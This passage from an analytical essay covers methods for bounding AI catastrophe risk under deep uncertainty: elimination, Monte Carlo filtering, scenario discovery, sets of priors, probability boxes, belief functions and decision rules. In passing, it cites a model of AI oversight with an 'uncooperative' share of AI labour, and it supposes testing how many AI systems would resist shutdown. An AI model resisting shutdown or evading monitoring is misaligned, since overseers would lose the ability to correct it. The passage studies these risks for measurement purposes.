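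The same kind of reasoning works well where the record is very long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The formula gives about the same figures with H = 1 and cut-offs of one in a million and one in ten. So a cut-off 100,000 times as strict weakens the bound only about sixfold. A longer record tightens the bound much more. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit tenfold, to one in 870,000.

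*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) warns that such bounds can give a false sense of security, because observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. The anthropic shadow arises for the same reason. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their own bounds. A more basic obstacle to applying such bounds to AI is that they assume a constant rate of catastrophe.

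Analysts who count surviving samples can also vary their cut-offs. EleutherAI doubled its rejection limit and found little effect on its results, but trying only one alternative value is a weak test. A more useful test is to keep moving the cut-off until the conclusion changes, and then ask whether anyone on the panel would accept that value.

### Monte Carlo filtering

Hornberger and Spear developed a way to ask which parameters separate acceptable model runs from unacceptable ones. Ratto, Pagano and Young (2007), in *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling*, describe the method, known as Monte Carlo filtering:

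1. Draw many combinations from the starting ranges and run the model.
2. Sort the runs into two groups, those that meet a condition and those that don't.
3. For each parameter, plot the share of each group that lies below each value, and find the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This gap is the Smirnov statistic. It is near 0 if the parameter has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if its values separate them completely.

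Ratto and colleagues apply this to a controller that keeps a chemical reactor at a steady temperature. One setting determines how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, and a second determines how strongly it reacts to the accumulated error. They drew values for both evenly between 0 and 10 and checked whether each pair kept the reactor stable. The gap was 0.84 for the first setting and 0.19 for the second, so stability depended mainly on how strongly the controller reacted to the current error.

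Although the method doesn't need anyone's considered prior, the analyst still has to space the draws. For the incident model, sort the combinations that survive A and B by whether the ten-year risk is above 10%. The gaps are:

| Spacing of L | Spacing of s | Gap for L | Gap for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Natural | Logarithmic | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Logarithmic | Natural | 0.63 | 0.36 |
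| Natural | Natural | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The fraction s looks more important than L in three rows and less important in the other. An analyst who tried only the second row might conclude that counting incidents is not worth doing.

A small gap does not prove that a parameter is unimportant, either. Ratto and colleagues note that parameters can compensate for one another when the model multiplies or divides them, and that the test can miss this because it looks at each parameter separately. Pappenberger, Iorgulescu and Beven similarly warn in *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)* that one-dimensional scatter plots and rank correlations can mislead. Plotting pairs of parameters helps in simple cases. If a model adds two numbers between 0 and 1 and the condition is that the sum exceeds 1, the acceptable pairs form an obvious triangle. With more than 20 parameters,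 however, barely 5% of the runs typically meet the condition, which leaves few points in which to find a pattern.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery, Bryant and Lempert's approach, is a way to find a readable description of the dangerous cases. According to *REDS* (2019), analysts use it when they don't know the distributions of the inputs, and a "scenario" is a region of the input space that interests them. The usual tool is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with a box around all the sampled combinations and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of dangerous cases in the box. The analyst stops when the box is a good compromise between containing only dangerous cases and containing most of them.

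For the incident model, one such box is "more than 0.33 incidents a year, with more than 3.3% of them catastrophic". Every combination in it has a ten-year risk above 10%, which readers can check by multiplying the two limits. This holds under any spacing.

The claim that a box captures most of the danger depends on the spacing. With logarithmic spacing for both parameters, this box contains a little over 40% of the surviving high-risk combinations, and no box that contains only high-risk combinations contains many more. The real boundary is a curve along which L falls as s rises, which a box fits poorly. The spacing also affects which slice PRIM removes. The analyst should therefore present a box as an example of how the risk could be high, not as a complete account of when it would be.

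### What would narrow the range most

The practical product of these tests is a list of agreements and measurements with the risk range that each would leave. For the incident model with criteria A and B in force, the list might look like this:

| New agreement or finding | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 99.995% |
| At most one incident a year | 0.0001% | 99.995% |
| At least one incident a year | 0.01% | 99.995% |
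| Seven more years without a catastrophe | 0.0001% | 95% |
| At most one incident in 100 is catastrophic | 0.0001% | 63% |
| At most one incident in 1,000 is catastrophic | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| At most one incident a year, and at most one in 1,000 is catastrophic | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

If the parties agreed that s above 0.001 is implausible, the maximum would fall to 9.5% immediately. Reaching the same bound from the record alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

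Unfortunately, s is the kind of parameter that the two camps disagreed about in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The parties also couldn't settle its value soon by counting incidents. Under the same 5% cut-off, ruling out values of s above 0.001 would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe, which at ten incidents a year again means 300 years. The parties would have to base any agreement on s on an argument about how incidents escalate, and a sceptical member could reasonably ask to see that argument.

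A better count of incidents is much easier to get. A finding of at most one incident a year would not change the maximum by itself, but combined with the limit on s it would lower the maximum from 9.5% to 1.0%. So the parties should consider pairs of findings before they drop an easy measurement from the list.

The ranking also depends on which end of the risk range matters. Showing that there is at least one incident a year would raise the lower bound on risk a hundredfold but narrow the range by only about 0.01 percentage points. That could change the decision of someone who would act at a risk of 0.005% but not of someone who would act at 10%. A count could also contradict criterion A, as 50 incidents a year would, so the analyst should work out the range for each possible result before anyone pays for the study.

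EleutherAI made a list of this kind for its model of AI oversight by changing one input at a time from its central value. Either tripling the effort spent on monitoring or fixing known misbehaviour about six times as fast would keep the uncooperative share of AI labour below 10%. Changing any one of the other inputs (leakage from human developers, today's uncooperative share, or the relative skill of AI and humans at monitoring) would not. The method needs no distributions over the inputs, and the results suggest that measuring human leakage more precisely would do little to reduce uncertainty about the long-run outcome. But the factors of three and six hold only when all other inputs are at their central values, several of which EleutherAI considers weakly supported.

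### What to disclose

Murray and colleagues hope that by publishing specific numbers they will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. A risk range can serve the same purpose if readers can change any choice and recompute it. For that they need:

- the equations or code, including any alternative model structures the analyst tried;
- every starting range, with a reason for each edge;
- the exact wording and cut-off of each criterion, the evidence for it, who accepted or rejected it, and the voting rule;
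- the date on which the parties fixed the criteria, the date of the first model run, and any later changes, with the risk range before and after each;
- the search method, the number of starting points, and whether the analyst proved that the ends are the true extremes or only failed to find anything beyond them;
- the full parameter combination at each end of the range;
- the range after removing each criterion, and important pairs of criteria, and after moving each edge and cut-off.

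An analyst who also reports shares of surviving points should add the spacing of every parameter, the number of draws and the random seed. The appendix to EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, for example, gives the range and spacing of all seven sampled parameters, the fixed values of the others, the rejection rule and the number of draws (260 for one figure and 900 for another). It also fixes the seed, so anyone who runs the same code should get the same figures.

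The parameter combinations that give the lowest and highest risks deserve a prominent place because readers can check them without repeating the search. Under criteria A, B and C, the highest risk in the incident model comes from ten incidents a year, of which one in 1,000 is catastrophic. A reader can confirm with a calculator that this gives 9.5%, then look for a combination that passes all three criteria and gives a higher risk.

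## Sets of priors, belief functions and decisions from a range

Elimination can leave out judgements that people share. The parties to the incident model might all think that ten incidents a year is possible but much less likely than one. Elimination can't use that judgement, because it only keeps or rules out each value. A full prior would use it, but would also require many other judgements that the parties don't share. Sets of priors, probability boxes and belief functions use more information than a range alone and less than a full prior.

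### Updating every prior in a set

An analyst who can't justify a single prior can collect all the priors that the parties consider reasonable, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the lowest and highest results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, and Peter Walley developed a general theory of sets of priors in a 1991 book. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares this updating method, called the generalised Bayes rule, with its main alternatives.

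Suppose the parties want the chance that the next AI incident will be catastrophic. They describe each prior for s, the catastrophic fraction, by its mean m and its strength k (technically, a beta distribution). The strength says how many past incidents the prior is worth as evidence. After n incidents without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one is catastrophic is:

km / (k + n)

The parties agree that k is 2 but can't agree on m, so they allow every value of m between 0 and 1. The chance of catastrophe therefore starts anywhere between 0 and 100%. After 100 incidents without a catastrophe, it lies between 0 and 2/102, or about 2%, and after 1,000 it is at most 0.2%. Statisticians call this starting point near-ignorance. It leaves the chance for the next incident completely open but still allows learning, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*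 (2007) notes for a general version of this model.

The learning depends on the agreement about k. If someone insists on including a strength of a million, the upper end after 100 incidents is still 99.99%. With a more extreme set of priors, the evidence doesn't narrow the range at all. Gong and Meng prove that if the priors put an event anywhere from 0 to 100%, and all of them give the evidence at least some fixed positive probability, the range afterwards is still 0 to 100%. This is because the set contains one prior that gives the event a probability of 100% and another that gives it 0%, and Bayes' rule never changes either probability.

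Elimination has an advantage over the generalised Bayes rule. Under criterion B, the parties discard a catastrophe rate if it made the quiet record very unlikely. The generalised Bayes rule updates a prior that predicted badly but keeps it in the set.

According to *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), near-ignorance can also block learning when people can't observe the quantity of interest directly. Suppose the parties want to know what fraction of AI systems would resist shutdown, and their test misses 10% of those that would. They use the same set of priors, and 100 systems pass. A prior that puts almost all its weight on every system resisting can account for all 100 passes as misses. That explanation is absurd, but the set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty, so the upper end of the range stays at 100%. The paper considers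 hidden quantities by far the most common case in practice, and the goals of AI systems are certainly hidden.

### The reliability of language models

Sets of priors work much better when there are plenty of results to count. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate how often a language model completes a task correctly. The analyst supplies the test results, each kind of task's share of real use, and an interval for each setting of the prior. The method returns a range of posterior distributions for the success rate, or for the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure.

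Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on simulated results with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 tasks and the correct mix of uses, the posterior median ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. The widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. The true rate was inside that interval but above all the medians, because the medians vary only with the prior and don't account for sampling error. The researchers suggest using the lowest median as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions, but the bottom of the 90% interval would be safer.

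Separate intervals for the settings can also admit priors that nobody intended. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The researchers translate this into one setting between 8 and 18 and another between 2 and 4, where the expected rate is the first divided by their sum. But these intervals also allow the pair 8 and 4, which gives an expected rate of 67%.

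The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't suit agents that carry memory between tasks. In the simulation, a conventional analysis with a single prior gave a 90% interval nearly as wide as the one from the whole set, so most of the uncertainty came from the limited sample. For AI catastrophe, the uncertainty would come almost entirely from the priors.

### When evidence widens the range

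New evidence can widen the range whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation. Gong and Meng illustrate it with an old puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will go free and the other two will be executed, so A's chance of going free is 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B.

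If C is the one going free, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. If d is the chance that he would name B in that case, A's chance of going free is now d/(1 + d), which could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. By symmetry, A would have ended up with the same range if the guard had named C. Either answer would therefore have replaced the exact chance A knew before he asked with a range.

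*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a coin-tossing example in which a probability of exactly 1/2 becomes the whole range from 0 to 1.

The same could happen with an AI audit. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10% and that a planned audit has a 50% chance of finding a problem, but nobody knows how the audit's result relates to the risk. The whole 10% might lie in the cases where the audit finds a problem, or in the cases where it doesn't. Whatever the auditors report, the risk could then be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

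In both examples, the ignorance was there from the start but cancelled out in the average. Gong and Meng attribute the difficulty to an unspecified relationship between the evidence and the event, which no updating rule can supply. The parties could therefore avoid dilation by agreeing, before the audit, on how much more often it would find problems in dangerous systems than in safe ones. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study other updating rules, under which the range can narrow. Those rules have their own drawbacks, as the discussion of Dempster's rule below illustrates.

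### Probability boxes

A probability box bounds a quantity's cumulative distribution, which gives the chance, for each x, that the quantity is at most x. The analyst can build these bounds from a few agreed limits, averages or quantiles. Suppose the parties agree only that L, the yearly number of incidents, lies between 0.01 and 10, with a 50% chance that it is at most 1 and a 90% chance that it is at most 5.

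| x | Chance that L is at most x |
|---|---|
| From 0.01 to just below 1 | 0 to 50% |
| From 1 to just below 5 | 50% to 90% |
| From 5 to just below 10 | 90% to 100% |
| 10 | 100% |

The expected value of L then lies between about 0.9 and 3.5. The lower figure comes from placing each share of the probability at the bottom of its interval (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), and the upper figure from placing each share at the top. An agreed average also gives a bound. If the parties agreed only that L is never negative and that its expected value is 1, the chance that L is at least 5 could not exceed 1/5, since a higher chance would push the expected value above 1.

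A probability box for each parameter is not enough to bound the risk tightly, because the parties may not know how the parameters vary together. Suppose they also agree on a 10% chance that s is above 1 in 100. If L is above 5 as well, the ten-year risk is above 39%. How likely is it that both are high? For any two events with probabilities p and q, the chance of both lies between these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

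Here the limits are 0 and 10%, and independence would give 1%. Independence is a strong claim about the relationship, but people often assume it because they know nothing about that relationship.

The parties may at least be able to agree on the direction of the dependence between L and s. If high values of the two tend to occur together, the chance of both being high is between 1%, the figure under independence, and 10%. Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of dependence among the stages of an attack.

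The problem gets worse as the number of steps grows. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they are independent, but without assuming independence it could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Conditional chances, like those Cappelen and colleagues use, avoid this problem, but they are harder to judge and people have to agree on them.

A probability box also contains distributions that nobody would defend, such as one in which L can only be 1, 5 or 10. The parties have to agree on some probabilities to build the box, and the two camps of forecasters whose estimates differed by a factor of 250 might not agree even on a median.

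### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes that experts separately report the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. His partly hidden die shows one star and two blanks, and its other three faces are hidden. The belief in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6. The plausibility of a star is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, which is 1 - 2/6 = 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance about the three hidden faces.

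For AI risk, he writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Unlike the ordinary probabilities of an event and its opposite, C and N need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, you have an 80% belief in guilt but no belief in innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

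Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. An expert who says 0.25 could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, the expert has weighed all the evidence and considers a catastrophe fairly implausible, with a plausibility of 0.25. In the second, the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the plausibility is 0.997. A government would probably want to commission research in the second case but not in the first.

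Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned forecasters could hold the same belief in a catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] both assign 0.0005 to that belief, but they give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. The two sides would then disagree only about the case against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments point to different levels of belief.

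The method of converting to a probability is also a choice. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance term, I, and turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 25%. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, following the principle of indifference, would give 49.9%.

### Combining experts

To combine two experts with independent evidence, the analyst multiplies every entry in one triplet by every entry in the other. The product of two catastrophe entries, or of a catastrophe entry and an ignorance entry, counts towards catastrophe, and "no catastrophe" works the same way. The product of the two ignorance entries counts towards ignorance, and the product of a catastrophe entry and a "no catastrophe" entry counts as conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Under Yager's rule, the analyst adds the conflict to ignorance.

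In Lohn's invented example, the experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether to treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe. The analyst could also treat them as evidence against but trust each expert only 30%, which moves 70% of each triplet into ignorance. If the experts have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average.

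| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two statements give a combined belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that this variation between rules is an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability after conflicting sources are combined, so the last two columns are not a reliable risk range.

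The 0.042 figure is particularly suspect. Bayes' rule gives the same figure if both experts started from even odds, so that each one's evidence counted against a catastrophe. But suppose both started at 1%, and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. Each then has strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining that evidence gives a probability of 81%. Dempster's rule ignores the experts' starting probabilities, so an analyst who uses it to combine their final probabilities can treat evidence for a catastrophe as evidence against one.

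### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule uses an example of two doctors. One is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what is left, so the combined belief in a tumour is 100%, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

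If one expert on an AI panel gives 99% to no harm and 1% to a moderate accident, and another gives 99% to extinction and 1% to a moderate accident, combining their judgments with Dempster's rule makes the moderate accident certain.

Defenders answer that the conclusion follows from what the doctors said. Each completely ruled out the diagnosis the other favoured, so if both are right to do so, only the tumour is left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. Defenders say that anyone who finds it absurd doesn't believe both doctors are fully reliable, and should discount their opinions before combining them. With 90% trust in each doctor, meningitis and concussion get about 47% each and the tumour 1%.

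This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it means the answer depends heavily on a trust figure. The other option is to replace the rule. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01% and leaves the rest as ignorance, which seems sensible, but the result can depend on the order in which the analyst adds the experts. If a third expert with [0.5, 0.5, 0] joins the two in Lohn's example, the combined belief is 0.16 when the third expert is added last and 0.115 when the 20% expert is added last.

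Updating by Dempster's rule on a single piece of evidence can also lead to a guaranteed loss. In the three prisoners puzzle, the rule raises prisoner A's chance of going free from 1/3 to 1/2 whether the guard names B or C. Gong and Meng point out that this requires the guard to be certain to name B if A goes free and also certain to name C, which is impossible. Someone who updates this way will accept bets before and after the guard speaks that together guarantee a loss. The generalised Bayes rule never leads to such a loss, but it can't learn from complete ignorance, whereas Dempster's rule sometimes can.

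### Deciding from a range

Decision-makers don't always need a narrower range. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk r lies between 1% and 40%, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a policy would halve the risk. The expected loss is 100r without the policy and 50r plus the policy's price with it.

Under the worst-case rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret at a given risk is how much its loss exceeds that of the best option at that risk.

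| Price of policy | Option | Cost at 1% risk | Cost at 40% risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No policy | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | Policy | 5.5 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 15 | No policy | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 15 | Policy | 15.5 | 35 | 14.5 |

At a price of 5, both rules favour the policy. It is worth its price if 50r is more than 5, so people with different estimates of r only need to agree on whether it is above 10%. At a price of 15, the threshold is 30% and the rules disagree. The policy has a lower worst-case loss than having no policy (35 against 40), but a larger maximum regret (14.5 against 5).

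With only these two options, the worst-case rule means acting as if the risk were 40%, the top of the range, and minimax regret means acting as if it were 20.5%, the midpoint. The worst-case rule therefore depends only on the upper end, which was 99.995% in the incident model because hardly anything ruled it out. Minimax regret is less extreme, but it depends on both ends, and therefore on the starting ranges used to set them.

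### Whether a decision-maker needs one probability

A Bayesian will object that the decision-maker has to choose anyway. Buying the policy at 5 makes sense only if they think the risk is above 10%, and declining it at 15 makes sense only if they think it is below 30%. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they held a single probability. On this view, the decision-maker might as well state that probability and defend it.

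Rules that work from a range can produce strange choices. If the government in the example with the policy at 15 has a third option, to pay 22 and remove the risk entirely, the largest regrets become 18 for doing nothing, 14.5 for halving the risk and 21 for removing it. Minimax regret therefore switches from doing nothing to halving the risk, even though halving is not the cheapest option at any level of risk. Tossing a coin between doing nothing and removing the risk would cost 50r + 11 on average, which is 4 less than halving it, whatever r is.

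Dilation causes a problem for the worst-case rule. Before the audit in the example, the risk is known to be 10%, so a policy that halves it for a price of 7 isn't worth buying. After the audit, the risk is known only to be between 0 and 20%, and the worst-case rule says to buy the policy whatever the auditors found. A decision-maker who foresees this would have a reason to cancel the audit.

Defenders of imprecise probability reply that Savage's conditions assume what is in dispute, because one condition requires that a person can rank any two options. Walley interprets a range in terms of betting prices. Someone with a range of 1% to 40% would pay up to 1 for a ticket worth 100 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for 40 or more. Between those prices they would neither buy nor sell, and no combination of these trades guarantees them a loss. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026)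 interpret ranges similarly in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They take a range of 25% to 50% to mean that the event is at least as likely as two heads in a row with a fair coin and at most as likely as heads on a single toss.

A government can't always decline both options, since not adopting the policy is also a choice. But buying the policy at 5 shows only that the government is acting as if the risk is above 10%, which is consistent with both 11% and 40%. It doesn't show that the government had a specific estimate all along.

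The Bayesian objection seems strongest when one person makes a long series of choices, because that person can usually avoid the odd results above by settling on a probability and keeping to it. It is weaker for a panel whose members hold different probabilities. They can vote on a policy without a common estimate, and attributing a single number to all of them would misrepresent their views. An analyst can give the panel the risk range and the break-even risk for each policy, and members who have their own probability can compare it with the break-even risk.
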